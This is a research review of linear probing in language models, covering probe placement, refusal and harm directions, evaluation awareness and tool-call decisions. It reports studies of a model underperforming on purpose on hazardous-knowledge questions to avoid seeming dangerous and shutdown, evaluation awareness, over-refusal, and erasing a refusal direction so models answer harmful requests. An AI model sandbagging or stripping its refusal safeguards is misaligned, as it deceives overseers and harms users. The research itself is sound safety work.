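| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | LN2, 60% depth | Best layer and place |
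|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

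On the residual stream, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, with an average of about half a point. Probing LN2 at the same depth gained 2.44 points on average. About two of those points therefore came from probing a different place within the layer.

Depth matters, since choosing the best residual-stream layer for each model recovers 39% of the largest possible gain. In eight of the nine models, choosing the best place within the last layer gains no more than that. The full gain requires changing both the layer and the place within it, and the share attributed to depth depends on which change is made first. The averages also hide variation between tasks. LN2 at 60% depth beat the usual last-layer probe in 168 of the 216 combinations of model and task.

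LN2 is close to the residual stream:

LN2(ℓ) = g ⊙ r / size(r), where r = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ)

Here size(r) is the root mean square of the coordinates of r, and g is a list of learned factors, one for each coordinate. Unlike h(ℓ), LN2 leaves out the layer's MLP update and is normalised. Normalisation could raise accuracy even if it did not make the label more separable.

The probe's penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the activations. If every coordinate becomes ten times as large, weights one tenth as large produce the same scores, and the penalty shrinks by a factor of 100 because it adds up squared weights. The same penalty setting is therefore stricter where activations are small than where they are large. Standardising the features (giving every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) largely removes the problem. Odonnat and colleagues did this for the image models.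 For the language models they followed the benchmark's own protocol, and they don't mention standardising in their description of it. Under that protocol, the probe trains on only 8 to 16 examples per label and stops after at most 100 iterations, which can be too few when features are badly scaled.

Normalisation can also help when token activations are averaged, which is how Odonnat and colleagues represent a text. If one token has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 9), the average is (0.5, 4.5), and the longer vector dominates. If the model first scales both vectors to the same length, they contribute equally to the average.

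Their measurements could separate these explanations, because they include the normalised input to attention in the next layer, which is the residual stream after the current layer, normalised. If this input did about as well as LN2, normalisation would explain most of the gain. If it did no better than the raw residual stream, the likelier reason would be that LN2 leaves out the MLP update. LN2 was part of the best combination in all but one model, but its margin may have been small. Someone who standardises the activations and has thousands of labelled prompts may therefore gain less than 2.44 points. The last layer was also at a disadvantage, because the baseline used its raw output instead of the normalised vector that the unembedding takes as input.

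Odonnat and colleagues chose both LN2 and the 60% depth after seeing the results on these nine models and 24 tasks, and they acknowledge this for LN2. The best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for the other two families, and 60% was the average. LN2 did well in all three families, so its performance is unlikely to be a fluke, but the gain on new models and tasks will probably be somewhat smaller than estimated.

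### From classifying texts to predicting behaviour

The averaged results are harder to apply to refusal probes, most of which read the last token of the prompt. At the last layer, an average over a whole text mixes the predictions for all its words. The vector at the end of a chat prompt is used to predict the start of the reply, which is much closer to what a behaviour probe must predict. A low score for an averaged last layer is therefore only weak evidence against probing that layer at the last token.

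The labels also differ, because topic, sentiment and sarcasm are properties of a text, so the probes for them are all concept probes. Three of the models in the table also appear in the refusal studies by Miao and colleagues and by Kazei. In all three, refusal was easiest to predict past 60% depth, though only by a small margin in Kazei's study. Neither study tested LN2, so it could still be a good place to probe for refusal.

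### Evaluation awareness in a 70-billion-parameter model

Safety researchers have found that probe performance peaks early for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied it in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Safety tests become less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Asking the model whether it is being tested may give the test away, so researchers can use a probe to check without asking.

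Nguyen and colleagues built six sets of training examples and computed one probe per set and layer, 480 in all. Each is the difference between two average activations, scaled to length 1:

w = mean(h in testing examples) − mean(h in deployment examples)

In one training set, for instance, each example contains a question about whether the model is being evaluated, followed by a prefilled answer of "yes" or "no". The two averages come from the tokens of these answers. To classify a new prompt, the probe scores every token and averages the scores. For each training set, Nguyen and colleagues kept the layer with the highest AUROC on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes questions about whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment.

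The best probes from four of the six training sets reached AUROCs between 0.794 and 0.829. All four read layer 23 or 24, about 30% of the way through the model. The weakest of the six scored 0.642 at layer 71, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as further evidence that early layers encode evaluation awareness more distinctly.

That inference does not hold, because the probe at layer 71 was trained on a different set from the one that reached 0.829. Layer 71 was the best of all 80 layers for its own training set, so layers 23 and 24 did no better with the same examples. Its low score is not far above the 0.598 that a simple count of special characters achieves, and probably reflects the training data more than the depth. Measuring the effect of depth would require training probes on the same set at every layer. The agreement among the four better training sets is more persuasive, although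 Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the layers and to report these scores.

These are also concept probes, but a separate experiment tested whether their directions affect behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and told it to underperform so that it would not appear dangerous, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy at every strength they tried. Telling the model in the prompt that it was no longer being evaluated and would not be shut down recovered 83% of it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not rely on these representations when it underperforms on such questions.

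## Refusal: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The third view is that the best place to probe depends on the property you want to predict. Refusal is a good test of this view because it usually involves both a concept (the request is harmful) and a behaviour (the model declines). If a model represents the two separately, probes for them may need different layers, and perhaps different tokens.

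### A single direction for refusal

Much of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction r in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Adding r to the activations made the model refuse harmless instructions. Erasing it made the model answer harmful ones. If r has length 1, erasing it means replacing every activation h with

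h′ = h − (r·h) r

so that r·h′ = 0 and the activation no longer varies along r.

Each candidate for r was a difference between two averages, taken at one layer and one of the last tokens of the prompt:

r = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by intervening on held-out prompts. They looked for a direction that stopped refusals when removed, with little other change, and caused refusals when added. They therefore chose the layer where steering worked best, but a probe may be most accurate at a different layer.

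The selection rule in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because directions there can lie too close to the rows of the unembedding. Erasing such a direction might only stop the model from writing words like "Sorry", without affecting whatever leads it to refuse. This is a good reason not to steer at the last layers, but they can still be worth probing. If the goal is only to predict refusals, closeness to the refusal words helps, as the log-odds derivation suggests.

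*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the final normalisation and unembedding to the intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, while the model wrote 17 refusals. At layer 18, "sorry" was never the top-ranked token where the model went on to write it. It ranked top in 14 of the 17 refusals at layer 22, and in all of them by layer 23. The exclusion begins four fifths of the way through the layers, at 22.4 in this model, which is almost exactly where the refusal words come to dominate. The study warns that this does not show where the model decides to refuse.

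Because harm and refusal usually occur together, the difference of averages doesn't show whether r represents harm, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

### Harm at the instruction, refusal at the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse by reading activations at two tokens. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second, which is the usual choice, is the last of the few fixed tokens that a chat template adds after the instruction, typically to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The activation at either token can reflect the whole request.

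The first experiment deleted the template tokens that follow the instruction and measured how often three models refused harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

| Model | Refusals with these tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues infer that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process the template. The drop for Llama-3 is large, but all three models still refused more than half of the requests, so the template cannot be the only source of refusals. A prompt without these tokens is also unlike the chats the models saw in training, which could itself weaken refusals.

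Their main experiment compares activations at the two tokens. At each layer, they average the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, which gives a centre μ_R, and those of harmless requests that it answered, which gives a centre μ_A. Any other request then gets the score

s = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

A positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, because they separate harm from refusal. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

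At the last instruction token, these cases mostly grouped by harm. Harmful requests fell near μ_R even when the model answered them, and harmless requests fell near μ_A even when it refused. At the last template token, the requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

The evidence is firmer for the harmless requests than for the harmful ones, because the harmless requests that the models refused all came from one dataset, XSTest. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and a similar dataset, so Zhao and colleagues also needed a third, Sorry-Bench, to find harmful requests that the models answered. Without the template tokens, such requests were easier to find in the original datasets. The harmful requests compared at the two tokens may therefore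 differ in kind, and milder requests would lie further from μ_R whatever the token encodes.

Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all layers to give each request a harm score from the instruction token and a refusal score from the template token. In Llama-2, the two scores had what they call a relatively strong positive correlation across refused harmful and answered harmless requests, which they show in a scatter plot without giving a coefficient. Harmless requests that the model refused had low harm scores, while many of the harmful requests it answered had positive ones. Because the scores average over every layer, this result shows which token to read but doesn't show which layer to probe.

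The harm score was less reliable when Zhao and colleagues used it to classify individual requests. They counted a request as harmful if its score was above zero. This rule correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. For harmful requests that the models had answered, accuracy was 93.9% in Llama-2 but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The separation at the instruction token is therefore a tendency across many requests, though a different threshold might improve the accuracy for individual ones.

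A harm probe also depends on which kinds of harm are in its training data. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. On another dataset, the Qwen2 harm score detected only 21.5% of sexual content. Zhao and colleagues raised this to 94.1% by adding a few examples of sexual content to the harmful average.

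### Steering with the two directions

Zhao and colleagues then used differences between the averages as steering directions. The harm direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and answered requests at the last template token. In Llama-3, adding the harm direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, while adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harm direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models.

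The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama-2. That doesn't establish that they do different things, since both can cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task where recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should then answer "Certainly", even though that sounds like compliance.

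Without steering, the model normally answered "No" for a harmless instruction. Steering towards harm changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, steering away from harm produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not. The harm direction seems to change the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question.

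This is the best evidence that the two directions differ in function, though the comparison is not perfectly matched. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction tokens alone. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from which tokens they steered. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes answered the original instruction instead.

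### Labels that cannot tell harm from refusal

An example shows why the mismatched cases matter so much. Suppose a layer records harm in one coordinate and refusal in another, and there are 100 requests of each of four kinds.

| Requests | Used for | Activation (harm, refusal) | Score along harm direction (1, 0) | Score along refusal direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | training | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
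| Harmless, answered | training | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful, answered | test | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless, refused | test | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Both directions are 100% accurate on the training requests, but they disagree on all 200 test requests. On the test requests, the refusal direction predicts refusal with 100% accuracy and detects harm with 0% accuracy, and the harm direction has the opposite results.

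A probe trained on the first two rows has the same labels whether they are called "harmful" and "harmless" or "refused" and "answered", so what it learns depends on the activations. As in the film review example, it learns a direction proportional to the difference between the two groups. Suppose the harm coordinate is twice as large as the refusal coordinate at an early layer, so that the training activations are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The probe then learns (2, 1). A harmful request that the model answered, at (2, −1), scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe wrongly predicts a refusal. If the refusal coordinate is instead twice as large as the harm coordinate at a later layer, the probe learns (1, 2). The same request, now at (1, −2), scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe correctly predicts an answer.

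A layer sweep on the training kinds of request would show 100% accuracy at both layers, even though accuracy at predicting refusal on the mismatched requests rises from 0% to 100% between them. Putting the coordinates on a common scale doesn't solve the problem, because the probe then learns (1, 1) and gives every mismatched request a score of 0. Training on equal numbers of all four kinds works because harmful requests then make up half of both the refused and the answered group, so harm cancels out of the difference between the groups.

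Mismatched cases, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, are less common than matched ones. A probe that only detects harm can therefore look like a refusal probe even when the test set includes some mismatched cases. If 10% of refused requests are harmless and 10% of answered ones are harmful, a perfect harm detector predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.90. Researchers who claim to have a refusal probe should report its performance on the mismatched cases separately. Similarly, if a model calls tools mostly when it needs them, a tool-call probe may be detecting the need for a tool rather than the decision to call one.

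Some studies deliberately exclude harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to keep abnormal behaviour out of its search for features that are active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. This is a sensible way to study ordinary refusals, but the selection alone cannot establish whether a feature tracks refusal or harm.

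### Read position and depth

Miao and colleagues used refusal labels to compare the same two kinds of read position, training probes at every layer on the end of the user's turn and on the last token of the template. In the early and middle layers, probes at the two positions did about equally well, with those on the user's turn slightly better. From layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 in Qwen3-8B, about halfway through each model, probes on the template token did better at every layer, and the gap widened with depth.

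| Model | Layer | AUROC, end of user's turn | AUROC, last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

The differences look small, but in Llama-3.1-8B the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 1.2% to 0.2%.

Some of this performance must come from detecting harm, since half of the requests were harmful and the models refused nearly all of those. The refusal rates that Miao and colleagues report on their validation requests imply that a perfect harm detector would predict refusal with an AUROC of roughly 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3-8B, and the probes did better than that at both positions. The end of the user's turn therefore probably encodes more than whether the request is harmful. It may already encode part of the refusal decision, or how dangerous the request looks, which would help to predict which harmless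 requests the model refuses. Either way, the roles of the two tokens are less distinct than Zhao and colleagues' averages suggest.

To remove harm from the comparison, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained a probe to separate harmless tasks that Llama-3.1-8B refused from harmless tasks that it answered. The tasks included translating a sentence or analysing its sentiment, and the sentences sometimes had alarming content. Probe accuracy rose gradually and peaked in the middle layers, earlier than it did for the refusal probes of Miao and colleagues.

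This peak is hard to interpret because the sample has only 48 refused harmless requests, all of them sentiment or translation tasks. The model answered every harmless request in the deciphering and document question-answering tasks. Predicting refusal from the task alone would therefore give an AUROC of nearly 0.8. Maskey and colleagues found that a probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. The mid-layer peak suggests that something beyond the task contributes, but a comparison within each task would be stronger evidence.

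They also trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmless tasks from refusals of harmful requests, and it was almost perfect from layer 1. They caution that this may reflect surface differences, because the two groups use different words and come from different datasets. An early peak can therefore mean that a probe has learned to tell the datasets apart.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a similar contrast within a single model. Its 108 matched sets of prompts came in three forms, which were already separable at layer 1. A direction for refusal did not exceed an AUROC of 0.95 until layer 31, and it reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. The paper concludes that the early separation cannot by itself explain refusals.

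### Knowledge refusals

Kazei studied a different kind of refusal, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. In Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the training data ended, so the probe could be detecting that a question is too recent rather than that the model will refuse. Kazei therefore also trained the probe only on questions about these later events, and it still beat the best classifier based on the question's wording by 9.6 percentage points.

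The refusal probe peaked at layer 28, the last layer, while a probe for whether the answer would be correct peaked in the middle of the model. This fits the view that the best layer depends on the property being probed, but the correctness result is weak because that probe beat the best prompt-based classifier by only 2.4 points, less than the variation between test sets. Kazei points out that the model must encode refusal somewhere because it is the model's own decision, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world.

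The best layer to probe for refusal also differs between models. In Gemma 2 2B it was layer 19, where the probe beat the best prompt-based classifier by 16.3 points. In Llama 3.2 3B it was again layer 28, but the margin was only 2.2 points and within the noise.

Kazei passed the direction of the Qwen3-1.7B probe through the unembedding to find the highest-scoring tokens. The top ten were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". At the last layer, the probe seems mostly to detect the opening the model is about to write. Such a probe may work well for this model's usual refusals and fail on refusals that open differently. Forcing the reply to begin with the same words, without changing any activation, produced about as many refusals as steering did. This suggests that the direction controls the first words, and that the rest of the reply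 follows from them.

### Earlier signals, later words

*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) finds that linear probes can decode refusal well before the final layer. Steering experiments suggest that the later layers contribute more to how the refusal is worded.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits refusal in Gemma-2-9B into two components. Removing the component behind "meta-style" deflections had a detectable effect from layer 9, while removing the one behind content-safety language had a detectable effect only from layer 20. Removing the content-safety component at layer 31 changed some replies from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A probe that reads this component late in the model may therefore partly predict the style of the refusal.

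*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces the path from harm to refusal in a multilingual model. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal tokens, as read at that layer, by 1.7, making them about five times as likely. The effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the same direction again at every token the model wrote restored much of the refusal behaviour. In this model, an early harm signal apparently leads to a refusal only if it persists while the model writes the reply. A single reading at the end of the prompt can miss a decision that develops this way.

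A probe that predicts well also doesn't necessarily steer well. Miao and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.990, but adding its direction to the activations raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 2.6 points, the same as adding a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe's direction raised the rate by 6.8 points, while a random one lowered it by 1.6.

Steering with several features related to the probe's direction worked better, and its effect depended on the layer. Miao and colleagues used it to reduce refusals of harmless but emotionally worded requests.

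| Steering at | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Qwen3-8B, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 21.35% | 22.91% |
| The layer with the best probe | 7.29% | 7.29% |
| An adjacent layer | 7.81% | 13.02% |
| The final layer | 16.15% | 24.48% |

The method changes the activation only at the last prompt token. A change to the final layer's output at that token can directly affect only the first token of the reply, so the poor results at the final layer do not imply that refusal is hard to read from this layer.

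## Tool calls and other actions: knowing and deciding

A model with access to tools can answer a question itself, or it can write a call to a program such as a calculator or a search engine and wait for the result. This choice is similar to the choice of whether to refuse a request. Whether the model needs the tool is a separate property from whether it calls the tool.

Tool calls are easier to label than refusals. In Qwen3, every call opens with the same special token, so when the model replies without reasoning first, its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. The log-odds of that token against any other are exactly linear in the last normalised activation, which is a good reason to expect late probes to predict calls well. No similar relation holds for whether the model needs the tool, which depends on what it would have got right without it.

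### Labelling need separately for each model

Earlier datasets labelled whether each question needed a tool and used the same label for all models, although a strong model may solve a problem that a weak one cannot. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, labelled the questions separately for each model. They had four models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, ten times each and without tools. They counted a question as needing a tool for a given model if that model got it wrong at least once. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called it.

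| Model | Questions | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Total mismatch | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 0.15 |
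| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 0.10 |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between needing a tool and calling one. MCC is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The models' calls were only weakly correlated with their needs. Llama-3.2-3B even used the calculator slightly more often on problems it could solve without one than on problems it couldn't.

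Some of the mismatch comes from the strict definition. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten runs. Increasing the number of runs from five to fifteen raised the average share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%.

### Two probes across layers and tokens

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict the need for a tool and another to predict the tool call, at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored both by MCC on the held-out 30% of questions. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA it did so in far fewer places, mainly near the last token in the middle and late layers of the Llama models. The call probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere on both datasets and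 did best in late layers near the end of the question.

The need probe can therefore be a much better guide to need than the model's own calls, whose highest MCC with actual need is 0.23. Asking the model first whether it needs a tool didn't help much either. The answers had MCCs between −0.04 and 0.23 with actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question.

It is less clear what the need probe reads. The arithmetic problems range from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, so a probe that only estimated the length of the expression would predict failure fairly well. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to read in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the text, but they report no comparison with a classifier that sees only the text. On arithmetic, the need probe may therefore be close to an ordinary concept probe, even though its labels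 describe the model's performance. The weaker signal on TruthfulQA is harder to explain this way.

### The angle between the two directions

If need and calling were the same thing to the model, the two probes should learn similar weights. The researchers compared the weights w_c of the need probe with the weights w_a of the call probe:

cos(w_c, w_a) = (w_c · w_a) / (|w_c| |w_a|)

In the Qwen models on arithmetic, the cosine between the two directions was fairly high over a sizeable region of intermediate layers and tokens, but at the last token it fell to near zero in the late layers. The pattern was similar in the other models and on TruthfulQA, though the directions were less aligned to begin with. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the cosine ended at −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this explains the mismatch, because the directions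 separate where the model would have to turn the need for a tool into a call.

Perpendicular weights do not establish this. In the invented refusal example, the harm and refusal directions are perpendicular, yet their scores differ only on mismatched requests. In the tool experiment, the labels themselves disagree on 27% to 54% of questions. Two accurate probes must reproduce that disagreement, so a low cosine between their weights is roughly what we would expect from the behaviour alone.

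The change with depth is more interesting, but it has another possible explanation. In the middle layers, the model may not yet have decided whether to call a tool, so the call probe has to rely on the same clues as the need probe, such as how hard the problem looks. Once the decision is linearly accessible at the last token, the call probe can read it directly, and its weights change.

A low cosine at the last layer also doesn't rule out that need influenced the decision. An MLP unit reads along one direction and writes along another, so a need signal at layer 15 could influence the call and still be perpendicular to the call direction at the last layer. Any need signal that remains there may be left over from earlier layers.

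### Recognising a need without acting on it

To find where the errors arose, Cheng and colleagues treated the prediction of the need probe at the last layer and last token as the model's recognition of need. For each question, they compared the actual need, the probe's prediction and the model's action. In most mismatches for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe predicted the need correctly but the model took the wrong action, a pattern they call the knowing-doing gap.

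The tracing appears to include the questions used to train the probe. That would be a serious problem on TruthfulQA, where the probe has 4,096 weights and only about 570 training questions. Another experiment in the paper gives a cleaner estimate. On held-out questions, the researchers forced the model to call the tool whenever the probe predicted a need and to answer directly otherwise, so any remaining mismatch is the probe's error. The last column of the table, calculated from the full datasets, shows how often a model that never called a tool would be wrong.

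| Model and questions | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides | Mismatch, never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

In the first row, mismatches made up 41.6% of questions and the probe was wrong on 9.4%, so it must have been right on at least 77% of the mismatches (32.2 of the 41.6 points). The same calculation gives at least 61% for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, but only 45% and 35% for the two models on TruthfulQA. The claim that most mismatches arise after recognition is therefore well supported for arithmetic and plausible for TruthfulQA.

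The gap also includes both missed calls and unnecessary ones. Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator but did not call it on 30.1% of all arithmetic problems, or about 74% of those where it needed one. If the held-out questions are typical, the probe detected the need in at least half of these cases. In Qwen3-8B, 1,526 of the 1,666 arithmetic mismatches were unnecessary calls, and never calling the calculator would have removed most of the mismatch.

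The tracing does not fully justify the word "knowing". With a perfect need probe, it would attribute every mismatch to the step from knowing to doing, even if the model never used the information the probe found. Only an intervention can test whether the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues steered with the call direction, which corrected 94.5% to 100% of the mismatched arithmetic cases and 66.2% to 99.1% of those in TruthfulQA. They did not steer with the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what the model recognises, and they accept that their evidence about need is correlational. Steering with the need direction would still be worth trying, because if it made calls more frequent, the model's decision would depend on that direction at least to some extent.

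### Other probes for need

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a stronger signal on a wider range of tasks. They used 15 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, factual questions and tracing computer code, each in easy, medium and hard versions. A task counted as needing a tool if the model failed when forced to answer without one. Their probe takes the last token's activations from all layers together. After training on 900 tasks, it predicted whether a tool was needed on 2,250 others, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models. Because the probe combines all layers, this score does not show at which layer the need for a tool becomes linearly accessible.

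The hard tasks include invented entities and arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, so part of the AUROC may come from the probe detecting that a task is hard. Within a single difficulty level, the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96, so difficulty level cannot be the whole explanation. However, a probe could also learn which of the 15 kinds of task the model tends to fail.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the reply, stating either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The prediction is useful, but because the model receives it as text, the experiment does not test whether the model uses the corresponding activations when it writes its own opening.

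Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper on AI agents that shares its main title with the survey on interpretability, gives more direct evidence that needing a tool differs from calling one. They trained a probe on transcripts of multi-step agent runs, labelled by whether the correct next step was a tool call. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions, close to the 74.0% it detected among all test steps that required a tool. If the probe had mainly been detecting the model's upcoming action, it should have done much worse on the steps where the model failed to act.

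This probe also raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that required no tool. It read sparse features (activations split into many components, few of which are active at once) from six layers, and 13 of its 20 most important features came from layer 23, the last. In this model, then, even the need for a tool was easiest to read late in the network. Setting the top features to zero changed the probe's predictions, but Tatsat and Shater point out that this doesn't show whether the features control the model's tool calls.

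### Predicting a call before the reasoning starts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which raises the question of when they decide. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the tool calls that two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, actually made on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. The probes read layer 20, about halfway through each model. Just before the first reasoning token, they reached an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

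Predictability then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. In over 80% of cases, the probe read the same decision before and after the reasoning. Some of the remaining cases are presumably probe errors, and in others the model may have changed its decision. The dip could reflect real reconsideration, but each reading covers only one token, and the first reasoning tokens may mostly encode the next few words. Attention can still retrieve the earlier signal from the end of the prompt.

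A probe can predict a model's action before the model has decided on it, because the prompt can make the outcome predictable. In one example, a user asks the model to play a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. A probe that detects this poor fit can predict that the model will not call the tool, even if the model decides only while reasoning. This is a particular problem for BFCL, because Esakkiraja and colleagues combined one set of requests that no available tool fits with another set that the tools can solve. They did not train a separate probe for whether a tool call was needed.

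They did test whether the direction affects behaviour, by adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other replies. The table gives the share of 100 held-out decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model | Calls stopped, When2Call | Calls started, When2Call | Calls stopped, BFCL | Calls started, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
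| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the specific direction used. When steering led to a tool call, the model's reasoning often contained made-up justifications for it. In the song example, the steered model set the volume to 100.

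However, the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can influence the decision, but it does not isolate the effect of the state before the first reasoning token. Changing the activations only at that point would be a better test. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first, which suggests that the added direction partly worked through the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the reasoning text only justifies a decision already made. Many decisions did not change under steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues note that this is compatible with a strong early commitment, but it could equally mean that the direction captures only part of what determines a tool call.

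### Locating the call by intervention

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used interventions from the start. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts for Qwen3-8B, and the prompts in each pair differed by only one verb. The model called a tool when the verb was one like "add" or "build", and replied in text when it was one like "discuss" or "explore". They kept only pairs that produced this contrast, and ran the model with reasoning turned off so that the first token revealed the decision.

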